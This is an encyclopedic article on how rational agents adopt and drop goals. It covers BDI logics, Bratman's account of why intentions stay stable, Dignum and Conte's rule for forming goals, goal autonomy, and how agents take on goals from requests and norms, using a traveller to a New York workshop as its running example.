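# Goal adoption and goal dropping in rational agents

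## Desires, goals and intentions

In the theory of rational agency, goal adoption is any step by which an agent acquires a goal, and goal dropping is any step by which it stops having one. An agent is anything that acts on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a robot or a program that books flights. Philosophers of action, logicians and designers of software agents have all tried to formulate rules for both steps. Without such rules, an agent can adopt conflicting goals, keep pursuing goals it can't achieve, or abandon good goals at the first distraction.

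Take an agent that has the goal of going to New York to attend a workshop. It may arrive. It may find the journey impossible, because a storm has closed every airport and the trains have stopped. It may learn that the organisers have cancelled the workshop, which leaves the journey possible but removes the reason for it. Or, with the flight booked and the workshop still on, it may receive a better invitation, to a meeting in Chicago the same week. Hardly anyone would dispute that the agent should stop trying to get to New York once it is there. The other cases are harder, and the way a designer settles them fixes how firmly the agent holds on to what it has started. (In the formal theory of Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal specify how it is committed to that goal.)

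Much of the formal work uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg describe in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world and itself, and they may be false. Desires are situations the agent prefers or actions it wants to perform. Intentions are the feasible actions, plans or situations it has committed to. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs on new information, deliberates about what to do next, acts, and revises its intentions. Goals, which are not part of the model's name, sit between desires and intentions.

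### From desire to goal to intention

A person can rationally have desires that conflict or that she cannot satisfy. She can want to be in New York on Thursday and also want to be at home for a birthday that day, or want to be in New York in ten minutes. But she cannot sensibly set out to bring all of this about. A goal is a state that the agent has selected to bring about or maintain, and the usual requirement, as Dignum and colleagues put it, is that an agent's goals be achievable both individually and together.

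When a new goal conflicts with an existing one, an agent can restore consistency by rejecting the new goal or dropping the old one. Its choice may depend on how urgent or valuable each goal is. In the case of the Chicago invitation, the agent therefore has to consider adoption and dropping together.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, turned these requirements into a logic. They represent each way the world might be, as far as the agent knows, as a belief tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. An agent that does not know whether the trains are running has at least two belief trees. Removing the branches that the agent does not want leaves a smaller goal tree inside each one, and the agent's goals are whatever holds in all of its goal trees. Keeping only the branches of the goal trees that the agent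 has committed itself to attempting leaves intention trees, which give its intentions. Every belief tree must contain a goal tree, and every goal tree must contain an intention tree, so the agent cannot have a goal that it believes it has no way to reach, and cannot intend what is not among its goals.

Rao and Georgeff's strong realism requires an agent to believe that it can achieve its goals. Suppose that in one of the agent's trees a strike goes ahead and no branch leads to New York. The agent is then only unsure whether it can get there, but strong realism still rules out the goal. A weaker condition, that the agent must not believe the goal unachievable, would let the agent keep it. Many ordinary goals meet only the weaker condition. The distinction also matters for dropping goals, since no longer being sure that a goal can be achieved and being sure that it cannot are different grounds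 for giving it up.

Another problem is an axiom in many BDI logics under which an agent also has as goals whatever it believes its goals imply. Dignum and colleagues give the standard objection that anyone who wants a tooth filled, and believes that pain is inevitable, would then have pain as a goal. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by allowing extra goal trees that match none of the agent's beliefs, including one in which the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. Because pain does not occur in all the goal trees, it is not a goal, even though the agent is certain that the filling will hurt. This matters because, if pain were a goal, a painless filling would leave the agent with a goal it had not achieved.

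An intention adds commitment to a goal, and the difference shows when a plan fails. If a storm closes the airports, the traveller drops the intention to fly to New York but can keep the goal of getting there and look up trains. If no trains are running either, the traveller drops the goal too, though the desire to be in New York may remain. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes the same pattern in its design for an agent. If the agent abandons a plan that was the means to a further intended end, it has to find another means. If the plan served only a desire, that desire may lead the agent to deliberate again later if an opportunity arises.

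The literature does not consistently distinguish these terms. Dignum and colleagues point out that most formal treatments include either desires or goals, but not both, and that Rao and Georgeff's logic does not represent desires separately. They also note that Michael Wooldridge, who wrote a book on the logic of rational agents, first says that desires can be inconsistent and later gives them axioms under which they cannot be. A "desire" in an older paper is often a goal in the sense used here.

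### Why an agent settles its goals in advance

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance. First, deliberation takes time and other resources, which limits how much of it an agent can do at the moment of action. Deciding early lets careful thought shape what the agent does later. Second, agents have to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. In his example, Bratman has settled on flying home to San Francisco on Sunday, so his wife can plan to meet him at the airport and he can arrange the rest of his weekend around the flight.

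The paper with Israel and Pollack sharpens the first answer by criticizing decision theory's picture of a rational agent. That agent picks whatever action has the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and desires. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps recalculate this at every instant. A real agent needs time to calculate, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its starting assumptions, so more thinking can make the decision worse.

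Settled plans help by focusing the agent's later reasoning. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plans to attend a meeting at a certain hour, and the same points apply to the New York example. Once the agent intends to go, it can think about how to get there instead of about everything it might do with the week. It also need not seriously consider incompatible options, such as a dinner at home on the evening of the workshop.

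Screening new options against existing plans works only if the plans are partial, since a fully detailed plan would rule out far too much. Bratman and colleagues describe an agent that plans to spend all its cash at lunch. The lunch plan is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, since the agent could use a credit card. The agent gains by leaving the method of payment open until it has to choose.

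The sources differ on the third role of an intention. In the 1988 paper, it concerns belief. An agent that plans to attend a meeting can normally reason on the assumption that it will be there, and so can book a restaurant near the venue. Logicians who formalise Bratman's ideas usually say instead that the agent tracks whether its attempts succeed and tries again if they fail. The two roles are compatible, but tracking is more useful for dropping goals, because an agent that does not notice success or failure will never know when to stop. Bratman and colleagues concede that a complete design would need an account of how the agent monitors its plans as its beliefs change. Rao and Georgeff mark in their trees whether each attempted action succeeded or failed, so that an agent can act on an intention without any guarantee of success.

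All of this depends on intentions being fairly stable, which is disputed. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given the agent's present beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, he held, there is in general no reason to act on the intention. If he is right, an agent hardly needs special rules for dropping goals, because it can just ask again what is best. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and affects other plans the agent has fitted around the original one. Reconsidering a trip, for example, also means reconsidering the hotel, the dinner with a colleague and the week's other appointments. He accepts the odd-sounding consequence that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have abandoned on reconsidering it. This seems right for an agent with limited time, though it leaves open how much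 stability is enough.

The stability of intentions has limits. On Bratman's view, an agent must reconsider an intention at once if it comes to believe that the intended action is impossible, as when the airports close. Learning that theatre tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby, may give the agent occasion to reconsider but doesn't oblige it to. The Chicago invitation is news of this second kind. Cancelling the workshop makes *attending* impossible, so the agent must reconsider that intention, but it can still make the journey. To conclude that it should not go, the agent needs some record of what the journey was for.

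### Goals to achieve, to maintain and to perform

*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) sorts the goals found in agent programming by whether they concern states or actions. An achievement goal is a goal to bring about a state that typically does not hold yet, such as being in New York. A maintenance goal is a goal to preserve a state, such as having a valid passport. A perform goal is a goal to carry out an action, such as giving a talk, whatever the result. The paper also includes the query goal, which is a goal to find out whether something is true. Perform goals fit the definition of a goal as a state, if a little awkwardly. Dignum and colleagues note that one can describe the goal of drinking coffee as the goal of being in a state where one has just drunk it.

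We can state these differences exactly with a few symbols from logic. In the table, *p* stands for "the agent is in New York" and *q* for "the workshop has ended".

| Symbol | Read as | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| BEL(*p*) | the agent believes that *p* | It thinks it is in New York, perhaps wrongly |
| GOAL(*p*) | the agent has *p* as a goal | Being in New York is one of its goals |
| ◇*p* | eventually *p* | It is in New York now or at some later time |
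| □*p* | always *p* | It is in New York from now on and never leaves |
| *p* U *q* | *p* until *q* | It stays in New York until the workshop has ended |

The formulas also use ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". An achievement goal is written GOAL(◇*p*), and a maintenance goal is written GOAL(□*p*). The requirement that goals be consistent is GOAL(*p*) → ¬GOAL(¬*p*), which means that an agent with *p* as a goal does not also have ¬*p* as a goal. An agent can still have both GOAL(◇*p*) and GOAL(◇¬*p*). If *p* means being in New York, for example, the agent can be there this week and somewhere else the next. But it cannot combine GOAL(◇*p*) with GOAL(□¬*p*), the goal of never being in New York.

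In ordinary speech, "she will stay until the workshop has ended" suggests that the workshop will end. Rao and Georgeff use a weak "until", in which *p* U *q* is also true if *q* never happens and *p* continues forever. So an agent that follows a rule of keeping a goal until it believes the goal has been achieved may keep that goal forever.

The kind of goal affects how it can end. An achievement goal, such as getting to New York, is complete when the agent arrives. GOAL(□*p*) requires *p* to hold at all future times, so the agent can never complete it, and a rule such as "drop a goal once you have achieved it" will never apply. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe two variants that are closer to what people usually mean by maintaining something. The first, *p* U *q*, has an end point, because the agent only has to keep *p* true until *q* holds. In the second, the agent waits until *p* fails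 and then restores it. They write this as □(¬*p* → ◇*p*), which means that whenever *p* fails, it eventually holds again. A person who renews her passport each time it expires has a goal of this second kind, which also has no end point.

An agent can also have a goal without working on it at the moment. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' general scheme, a newly adopted goal starts out suspended. It becomes active when the agent begins to pursue it, and can be suspended again if something more important comes up. The traveller who puts the New York booking aside for a day to deal with a burst pipe has not dropped the goal.

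### Two meanings of "goal adoption"

The phrase "goal adoption" has two uses, and confusing them makes some papers hard to follow. In research on social behaviour among agents, it often means only that one agent takes over a goal from another. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* describes it as the "transfer or adoption of goals from one agent to another", and *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* pairs it with goal delegation, where one agent hands over a goal and the other takes it up. In agent programming, the phrase has a much wider meaning. *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and colleagues, 2005) studies adoption and dropping as changes in an agent's goals from one execution step to the next. A goal counts as dropped if the agent has it before the step but not after it.

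If the traveller asks a booking program to get her to New York and the program accepts, it adopts a goal in both senses. If it then gives itself the goal of finding a cheap flight, which nobody asked for, it adopts a goal in the wide sense only. From here on, "goal adoption" has the wide sense, which includes taking over another agent's goal.

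## Forming new goals from existing ones

The booking program gives itself the goal of finding a cheap flight. The logics described so far restrict which goals an agent can have at the same time, but they don't explain where a goal like this one comes from. In *Intentional agents and goal formation*, first presented at a 1997 workshop, Dignum and Conte (1998) complained that theories of agents did not explain how agents acquire goals. A few years later, Dignum and colleagues still found that the way goals arise from desires was getting "scant attention".

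Dignum and Conte propose that an agent forms new goals from goals it already has, using its beliefs about what would help achieve them. They restated this account with Cristiano Castelfranchi in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance*, and the rule below follows that version.

### The rule and its parts

GOALx(*q* | *r*) ∧ BELx(INSTR(*p*, *q*)) → C-GOALx(*p* | GOALx(*q* | *r*) ∧ *r*)

Here *x* is the agent, ∧ means "and", and the upright bar means "as long as". INSTR(*p*, *q*) means that *p* is instrumental to *q*, so bringing about *p* helps bring about *q*. C-GOAL marks a candidate goal, which the agent has generated but not yet chosen to pursue. The formula means that if *x* has the goal *q* as long as *r* holds, and believes that *p* is instrumental to *q*, then *x* has *p* as a candidate goal as long as *x* still has the goal *q* and *r* still holds.

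In the New York example, let *p* again be "the traveller is in New York", but let *q* now be "the traveller attends the workshop" and *r* "the workshop is going ahead". She has the goal of attending as long as the workshop is going ahead, and she believes that being in New York would help her attend, so being in New York becomes a candidate goal.

GOALx(*q* | *r*) is a conditional goal. A traveller who plans to attend a workshop if it goes ahead normally takes that condition as given, and has something to do only if it holds. Replacing the bar with "and" would change her goal to the workshop going ahead and her attending it. She would then have a reason to save the workshop if it were in trouble, perhaps by offering to organise it herself. Replacing the bar with the "if" of standard logic would change her goal to making the sentence "if the workshop goes ahead, she attends" true. She could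 achieve that by getting the workshop cancelled, since in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.

The condition attached to the new candidate contains *r* twice, and both occurrences are needed. If the organisers cancel the workshop, the traveller may still have the conditional goal of attending if it were on again. GOALx(*q* | *r*) is then still true, and only the separate *r* at the end becomes false. Without that *r*, New York would remain a candidate destination for her after the cancellation.

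This condition supplies the record of what the journey was for, which the traveller needed when the workshop was cancelled. But it covers only some of the ways in which a journey can lose its point:

| What happens | Effect on the condition | Does the condition end the candidate goal? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers cancel the workshop | *r* becomes false | Yes |
| The traveller no longer wants to attend | GOALx(*q* \| *r*) becomes false | Yes |
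| The organisers move the workshop online | None: it is still on and she still wants to attend | No |
| A storm closes every route to New York | None | No |
| The traveller arrives in New York | None | No |

Once the workshop is online, the traveller no longer believes that being in New York would help, so the rule would not generate that candidate goal again. But this belief is part of the rule's left-hand side and does not appear in the condition after the bar, so the rule as written does not require her to remove a candidate she has already formed. Adding the belief to the condition would fix this. The storm and the arrival need different rules, for goals that are impossible or already achieved.

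### Why the result is only a candidate

If the rule produced a GOAL instead of a C-GOAL, an agent could end up with goals that conflict or that it cannot achieve. The traveller may believe that being on the noon flight would get her to New York and that being on the noon train would too. She would then have the goal of being in two places at noon, which breaks the requirement that an agent's goals be consistent. A means can also conflict with something unrelated to the end it serves, as the trip to New York does with the meeting in Chicago. A private jet would be instrumental to attending the workshop, but few travellers can get one, and Dignum and colleagues expect an agent to reject candidates that it does not believe it can achieve. This test does not settle how the agent should choose among the remaining candidates.

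Only goals can set the rule going, since its left-hand side has GOAL and not C-GOAL. The traveller has to choose New York before she starts to generate ways of getting there. Suppose she does, and suppose she lives in Utrecht and believes that being at Schiphol, the airport near Amsterdam, would help. We can write *c* for the condition on her New York goal, so that the goal is GOALx(*p* | *c*), and *s* for being at Schiphol. A second use of the rule gives

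C-GOALx(*s* | GOALx(*p* | *c*) ∧ *c*)

Because *c* already contains *r*, the goal of being at Schiphol also depends on the workshop. If she then adopts the goal of catching a train to the airport, that goal will contain all of these conditions too. If the workshop is cancelled, she can therefore drop the whole chain of goals without having to check whether each one still has a purpose.

The rule also avoids giving the dentist's patient the goal of being in pain, because it generates only candidate goals that would help to achieve an existing one. Making an appointment becomes a candidate because it helps to get the tooth filled, whereas pain is only a result of the filling.

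### What counts as instrumental

Under this rule, the agent's beliefs determine which things are instrumental to which. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues, who take up Dignum and Conte's ideas in their work on agent programs, distinguish several ways in which one goal can serve another. A subgoal can be part of the larger goal. If the traveller's goal is to be in New York with a finished talk, being in New York and having a finished talk are its parts, and both must hold at the same time. A subgoal can also be a landmark, a state that the agent passes through on the way, such as being at Schiphol in their example. A landmark does not have to hold at the same time as the larger goal.

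The difference between parts and landmarks affects what the agent should do after it achieves the subgoal. If the traveller loses her slides on the plane, she should want a finished talk again. In one of van Riemsdijk and colleagues' definitions, a part becomes a goal again once the agent believes that it no longer holds. A landmark should not become a goal again for this reason. When the plane takes off, the traveller is no longer at Schiphol, but she should not try to go back. INSTR(*p*, *q*) covers both parts and landmarks, so an agent using Dignum and Conte's rule has to keep its beliefs about what would help up to date as it moves.

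Landmarks also suggest how a program could acquire such beliefs. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues imagine an agent whose library has one plan for getting from Utrecht to Schiphol and another for getting from Schiphol to New York. If the agent is in Utrecht and has the goal of being in New York, it has no plan it can start, because the New York plan applies only at the airport. But if each plan comes with a statement of what must be true before it and what will be true after it, the agent can find the plan that ends in New York, see that it starts at Schiphol, and adopt the goal of being there. The programmer then only has to describe what each plan requires and achieves, and the agent can work out the helpful intermediate states itself.

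The paper also proposes a simpler mechanism, a rule with beliefs and an existing goal on the left and a new goal on the right. It resembles Dignum and Conte's rule but has no candidate stage and, as the paper acknowledges, records no structure or order among the landmarks the agent adopts. An agent that stored the goal "be at Schiphol" through such a rule could not tell from that goal alone that being at the airport was a step towards getting to New York.

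### Goal autonomy

Dignum and Conte use the connection between old and new goals to define a kind of independence. An agent is goal-autonomous if it acquires a new goal only when it believes that the new goal is instrumental to one it already has. This is stronger than the rule, which describes one way for a candidate goal to arise but would allow others. Goal autonomy excludes those others, such as a user typing a goal straight into the agent's memory.

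If a stranger tells the traveller to stand on one leg, she learns that the stranger wants her to, and that is all. She acquires the goal only if standing on one leg would serve some goal of hers, such as being good company or getting away quickly. So another agent can influence her goals only through her beliefs. (Much the same holds when a norm rather than a stranger makes the demand.)

This is a weak kind of autonomy. An armed robber also works through the victim's beliefs. The victim wants to stay alive, comes to believe that handing over the wallet would help, and adopts the goal of handing it over, in accordance with the rule. A swindler who convinces the traveller that she needs a special permit to enter New York gets her to adopt the goal of buying one in the same way. Both victims are goal-autonomous. The definition is useful for separating agents that need a reason from agents that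 simply execute orders, but an agent that meets it can still be manipulated by threats or lies.

### Copying and helping

The rule doesn't mention other agents, but *p* can be anything the agent believes is helpful, including something another agent does or wants. Dignum and Conte use this to derive three forms of social behaviour from the rule.

An agent can form a goal by copying another's behaviour. Suppose the traveller comes out of the subway near the workshop and doesn't know which way to turn. She sees a man with a conference badge go left, and comes to believe that going left would help her reach the workshop. If we substitute "the traveller goes left" for *p*, the rule makes it a candidate goal. She doesn't need a view about what the man is trying to do. He might be leaving for lunch, in which case her belief is false and the candidate goal is a bad one.

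An agent can also copy another agent's goal. Suppose a doctoral student learns that her supervisor aims to publish at a particular workshop every year, and she believes that publishing there would help her own career. Publishing there becomes a candidate goal for her too. To copy the goal, she must have a belief about what her supervisor wants, but she can pursue it by other means. For example, the supervisor may publish by writing proofs and the student by running experiments.

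In helping, the agent's candidate is that the *other* agent should succeed. The traveller is due to give a joint talk with a colleague who still has no visa. She believes that her colleague's getting a visa is instrumental to the talk, so she acquires the candidate goal that the colleague gets one, and perhaps writes a letter to the consulate. With *y* for the colleague, *s* for what the colleague wants, and *q* for the joint talk, the rule becomes

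GOALx(*q* | *r*) ∧ BELx(INSTR(*y* achieves *s*, *q*)) → C-GOALx(*y* achieves *s* | GOALx(*q* | *r*) ∧ *r*)

In INSTR, the other agent's success must come first and the helper's own goal second. If they were reversed, the traveller would believe that giving the talk helps her colleague get a visa, perhaps because a published programme impresses the consulate. That belief may be true, but it gives her no goal of helping. It would matter only if she already had her colleague's visa as a goal, and the rule would then generate the talk as a means to the visa, the reverse of what this case requires.

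Researchers who study social agents call this kind of helping goal adoption in the narrow sense. It always serves a goal of the helper, but it need not be selfish, since that goal can be a friend's happiness. A more serious worry is that the condition after the bar mentions the helper's goal but not the other agent's. If the colleague decides that she would rather stay at home, the traveller still wants the joint talk, so the condition still holds. Unless "achieves *s*" is defined so that *y* must still want *s*, the traveller keeps the candidate goal of getting her colleague a visa that the colleague no longer wants, which most people would not call help.

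Later work by De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, focuses on interaction itself. It draws on behavioural science and gives a formal account in a logic for reasoning about actions and their effects. They observe that agents in goal-driven systems typically have to revise their goals because of an outside change, and then try to make their goals compatible with the new situation. In Dignum and Conte's account, an outside change affects an agent's goals either by changing what the agent believes would help or by ending a condition such as *r*.

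### Abstract goals

In Dignum and Conte's account, an agent has built-in abstract goals, such as being social or law-abiding. As van Riemsdijk and colleagues explain the idea, an agent often cannot really achieve such a goal but can approximate it through concrete ones. For example, the concrete goal of not speeding contributes to being law-abiding.

The rule applies with *q* as "the agent is law-abiding" and *r* as a condition that is always true, since the agent wants to be law-abiding whatever happens. Keeping below the speed limit then becomes a candidate goal that lasts as long as the abstract goal does. This is a little too simple, because the speed limit is irrelevant when the agent isn't driving. Either the concrete goal has to be "keep below the limit whenever driving", or the agent has to believe that keeping below the limit helps only while it is driving.

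An abstract goal, such as being law-abiding, persists after the agent achieves a concrete goal that serves it. After the traveller files her tax return, she still has speed limits to obey, customs forms to complete and another return to file next year. Her goal of attending the workshop, by contrast, ends with the workshop, as do the goals that served it. An abstract goal is thus a permanent source of concrete goals, and an agent may pursue it for as long as the agent exists without ever planning for it directly.

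"Instrumental" may not be the right word for the link between an abstract goal and the concrete goals formed from it. Being at Schiphol brings the traveller closer to New York, but she could describe her goal of being in New York without mentioning Schiphol. Keeping to the speed limit, by contrast, is part of being law-abiding. She therefore has to decide what an abstract goal amounts to in her situation, and two agents with the same abstract goal can reasonably decide differently. One might try to be social by going to the workshop dinner, and another by spending the evening with an old friend in Brooklyn.

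In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' agent program, the programmer decides which concrete goals follow from an abstract goal. The program stores abstract goals only as names, separately from concrete goals. A rule for adopting a concrete goal can have abstract goals, beliefs and messages from other agents as its conditions. For example, a programmer could write a rule that makes an agent adopt the goal of keeping below the speed limit if it has the abstract goal "law-abiding" and believes it is driving. The agent doesn't need to understand what "law-abiding" means, which makes the scheme easy to build. In Dignum and Conte's version, the link between the abstract and concrete goals is one of the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that learned of a new law could form a new concrete goal without anyone rewriting its rules. But it would need to understand the law well enough to know what counts as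 obeying it.

The topic has had little attention since. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (2022) describes abstract goals as under-studied, unlike the abstract plans that BDI agents routinely use when choosing how to achieve a goal.

### Goals from motives, in reaction and in anticipation

A few years before Dignum and Conte, Norman and Long (1995) took a different approach in *Goal creation in motivated agents*. Their agent has a set of motives in place of the top-level goals used in other designs. These motives lead it to create goals and to rank them differently as its circumstances change. A motive resembles an abstract goal in that both are standing sources of particular goals, but Dignum and Conte's rule always starts from an existing goal.

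Norman and Long are mainly concerned with when an agent creates a goal. It can do so in reaction to a situation or in anticipation of one, and they point out that earlier research had dealt mostly with reaction. If the traveller finds at the check-in desk that her passport has expired, adopting the goal of renewing it is the right reaction, but she will still miss the workshop. She needed to form the goal weeks earlier, while the passport was still valid. Norman and Long say their method lets an agent create goals in both ways, and they argue that this gives it more autonomy.

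Dignum and Conte's rule can lead the traveller to renew her passport early. If she wants a valid passport in June and believes that applying in April would help, applying in April becomes a candidate goal as soon as she has that belief. But the rule doesn't produce the belief. To have it, she must already have checked the expiry date and thought about how long the passport office takes. An agent that never looks ahead would satisfy the rule and still fail to renew in time.

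Van Riemsdijk and colleagues separate the question of when to look for new goals from the question of which goals to adopt. They suggest that an agent might start looking when it has no goals left, or no suitable plan for the goals it has, since otherwise it would sit idle. Those triggers would not have helped with the passport, because a traveller busy writing her talk has goals and plans for them, and sees no sign that she lacks anything as her passport runs out.

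### How far the rule goes

The quality of the candidates depends on the agent's beliefs about what helps, and the rule treats those beliefs as all-or-nothing. A lottery ticket and a well-paid job are both instrumental to being rich, though the ticket makes wealth only slightly more likely. The rule turns both into candidates on equal terms, because INSTR doesn't represent how *much* something helps or what resources it takes. The rule also doesn't check whether *p* is already true. If the traveller is already in New York, being there still helps her to attend, so the rule still makes it a candidate. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues avoid this in one version of their adoption rules by not counting as a goal anything the agent believes it has already achieved.

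The rule also generates many candidate goals. Money, health, knowledge and good relationships help with almost every goal an agent has, so each becomes a candidate repeatedly. The social forms add more, since any action the agent sees someone else take might be worth copying.

The number of new goals depends on how the agent handles the candidate stage. Suppose it sees five ways to achieve each goal, through four levels of subgoals. If every candidate automatically became a goal, the agent would adopt 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 new goals. If it chooses one candidate at each level before moving to the next, it has to consider only 20 candidates. But an agent that chooses early may commit to flying before it learns that airport staff are on strike. Exploring further before choosing avoids that mistake but takes longer.

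The hardest problem is explaining where the first goals come from. If every new goal must serve an earlier one, then every chain of goals must start with one the agent did not acquire this way, unless the chain goes on forever or runs in a circle. A circle could form if the traveller wants money, takes a consulting job in New York to earn it, and then wants money to pay for the trips there. If each goal could sustain the other, she would keep pursuing them after her original reason for wanting money had gone. The nested conditions prevent this by making the goal of being in New York depend on the original goal of having money, including any condition attached to it. The second goal of having money inherits the same dependence, so she drops both goals when the original reason no longer holds.

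The remaining possibility is that the agent starts with some goals, and Dignum and Conte accept this when they describe abstract goals as built in. This is a reasonable answer for a designed agent, because its designers gave it those goals. But it means the agent is autonomous only in the goals it adds to its initial ones.

Other accounts derive goals from things that aren't goals. Norman and Long start with motives. Dignum and colleagues describe a process that produces goals by filtering and ranking desires, obligations and norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues mention that an agent that hasn't eaten for some time might develop an acute desire for food, and that a long-standing wish to be rich might become a goal when the agent learns something relevant. These accounts can explain a goal that serves no earlier goal, but they are compatible with strict goal autonomy only if the agent also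 has a standing goal of satisfying its desires.

People also seem to acquire new final goals, which are goals held for their own sake. Someone who takes up running to lower her blood pressure may come to love it and keep running after her blood pressure returns to normal. Under Dignum and Conte's rule, she should drop the goal of running once the medical reason for it is gone. She may have had an abstract goal of enjoying life all along, which running now serves. But if a goal that broad is always available, almost any new goal will serve an old one, and goal autonomy will exclude very little.

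## Taking on a goal from a command, a request or a norm

Suppose the traveller's head of department tells her to go to the New York workshop, a colleague asks her to present their joint work there, or her contract requires her to attend one workshop a year. Because the goal comes from someone else, she first has to decide whether to take it on. If she does, she books the same flight as before, but the person who gave her the goal may later be able to call it off.

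### Cups, tools in use and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, explain how goals pass to things in a hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object has features and can do things. An agent is an object that serves a goal. An autonomous agent also has motivations, such as hunger or greed, from which it generates its own goals. "Agent" is therefore much broader here than usual, and includes even a cup of coffee, which serves the drinker's goal of storing coffee. People ascribe this goal to the cup, and Luck and d'Inverno do not claim that the cup literally has it. People can also disagree about whether an object is serving a goal. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea on a café table leaves it alone if he thinks the customer is still using it, and otherwise clears it away.

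An unused cup is the simplest case. Anyone can give it a goal by pouring coffee into it, and there is nobody to ask.

In the second case, from *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Anne is already using the cup as a paperweight when Bill wants it for his tea. Bill can try to share the cup by drinking from it without moving it, ask Anne to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel. Whether the cup takes on his goal depends on the goals it already serves, but only Anne and Bill can negotiate. The formal rule for sharing is too permissive, since it checks only that the cup does not already serve the new goals. It would let Bill lift the cup to drink while the cup is holding down Anne's papers. A booking program that serves two customers who both want the last seat on a plane needs a stricter rule that also checks whether their goals conflict.

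An autonomous agent can choose whether to adopt a goal offered to it. If Anne asks Bill to help her move a table, he will agree only if helping suits his motivations. The 1998 paper models this choice with a function that scores how much a set of goals would satisfy the agent's motivations, given the goals it already has. The agent adopts the goals on offer if no other set of goals it knows about would score higher.

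The formula is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose helping Anne scores 3 for Bill, and starting a report he has not yet taken on scores 5. Under the formula, he refuses to help, even though helping would do him some good and he might have time for both. A more natural test would be whether the benefit to Bill of helping outweighs what he would give up to do it.

The three cases also differ in how a goal ends. A cup keeps a goal until someone else releases it. If it is serving as a vase and a paperweight, and someone shuts the window that was letting in the breeze, it is then only a vase. Once the flowers are gone too, it is a plain object again. Bill can release himself from the goal of moving the table if, after he has agreed to help, Anne damages a relationship that matters to him and dropping the goal now best serves his motivations.

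Luck and d'Inverno do not specify how Anne might persuade Bill. If he follows Dignum and Conte's rule, she must convince him that helping her would serve one of his own goals.

### Recognising, accepting and complying with a norm

A norm applies to a whole class of agents, most of whom never meet whoever issued it, so there is often nobody to persuade them in this way. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance*, therefore divide the agent's response into recognising the norm, accepting it as a goal, and complying with it, and the agent can stop after any of these steps.

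Recognition means coming to believe that a demand is a norm. Suppose the traveller lands in New York and a man in uniform tells her to declare the cheese in her suitcase. If she already knows a norm from which this follows, such as a general duty to declare food, she can accept that the demand is a norm too. Otherwise she has to consider where it comes from:

- **Authority.** Is he entitled to issue such demands? A customs officer can ask about cheese, but cannot order her to carry a parcel into town for him.
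- **Scope.** Does the demand apply to her, in this place? A rule for arriving passengers does not bind someone who has come to meet a friend.
- **Motive.** Is he acting for the public, or for himself? If he wants twenty dollars in cash and she believes it will go into his own pocket, she should not treat the demand as a norm.

The test of motive is fairly lenient. She passes it as long as she does not believe the rule about cheese serves only the private interest of whoever issued it, even if she does not know what the rule is for.

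Recognition gives her a belief, and she can have that belief without any intention of obeying. A smuggler knows perfectly well that customs law applies to him. To get from the belief to a goal, Conte and colleagues use a special case of the rule for forming goals from existing ones. In the earlier notation, with *n* for what the norm requires, it looks like this:

BELx(NORM(*n*)) ∧ GOALx(*q* | *r*) ∧ BELx(INSTR(OBEY(*n*), *q*)) → N-GOALx(OBEY(*n*) | GOALx(*q* | *r*) ∧ *r*)

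So if *x* believes that *n* is a norm and that obeying it would help achieve a goal *q*, then *x* acquires the normative goal (N-GOAL) of obeying *n*, with the same condition as in the earlier rule. The traveller might accept the customs rule to avoid a fine, to get to the workshop without a scene, or to fulfil her abstract goal of being law-abiding. The rule for acquiring goals is the same for all these reasons, although her goal of being law-abiding outlasts her wish to avoid a scene, which ends once she has left the airport.

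Acceptance still does not guarantee compliance. She may intend to declare the cheese but find the customs desk closed, or she may skip the declaration to catch the last train. An agent weighs a normative goal against its other goals when it chooses among candidate goals.

### Obeying a norm and wanting what it requires

The goal in the rule is OBEY(*n*), not *n*. Where the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour, one driver may stay below 50 because that is the limit, another because she is carrying a cake, and a third because he is stuck in traffic. All three do what the norm requires, but only the first is obeying it. The second already had the norm's content as her own goal and would drive the same way if there were no limit.

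The first two drivers look the same to an observer until the speed limit changes. If the authorities raise it to 70, the law-abiding driver can speed up, but the driver with the cake has no reason to. Conte and her colleagues claimed in 1998 that a normative goal lapses when the norm behind it changes, which fits the first driver but not the second.

The rule as written does not quite produce this result. As with the workshop that moved online, the condition after the bar leaves out a relevant belief, here the belief that *n* is a norm. The goal arguably lapses anyway, because nobody can obey a norm that no longer exists, but an agent program that has stored "obey the limit of 50" will not work that out by itself. Adding the missing belief to the condition would again fix this, though the agent would still have to hear about the change. A driver who has missed the news will go on obeying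 the old limit.

### Does an obedient agent need to accept anything?

A designer could object that an agent that is supposed to obey doesn't need an acceptance step, because the designer can build the norms in as fixed constraints. The step also slows the agent down and gives it an opportunity to refuse.

Conte and colleagues reply that such an agent would not be autonomous. Norms are meant for agents that could do otherwise, so an agent that cannot violate a norm does not count as obeying it. An autonomous agent can also cope when two norms conflict, or when following one would be absurd in circumstances its issuer did not foresee.

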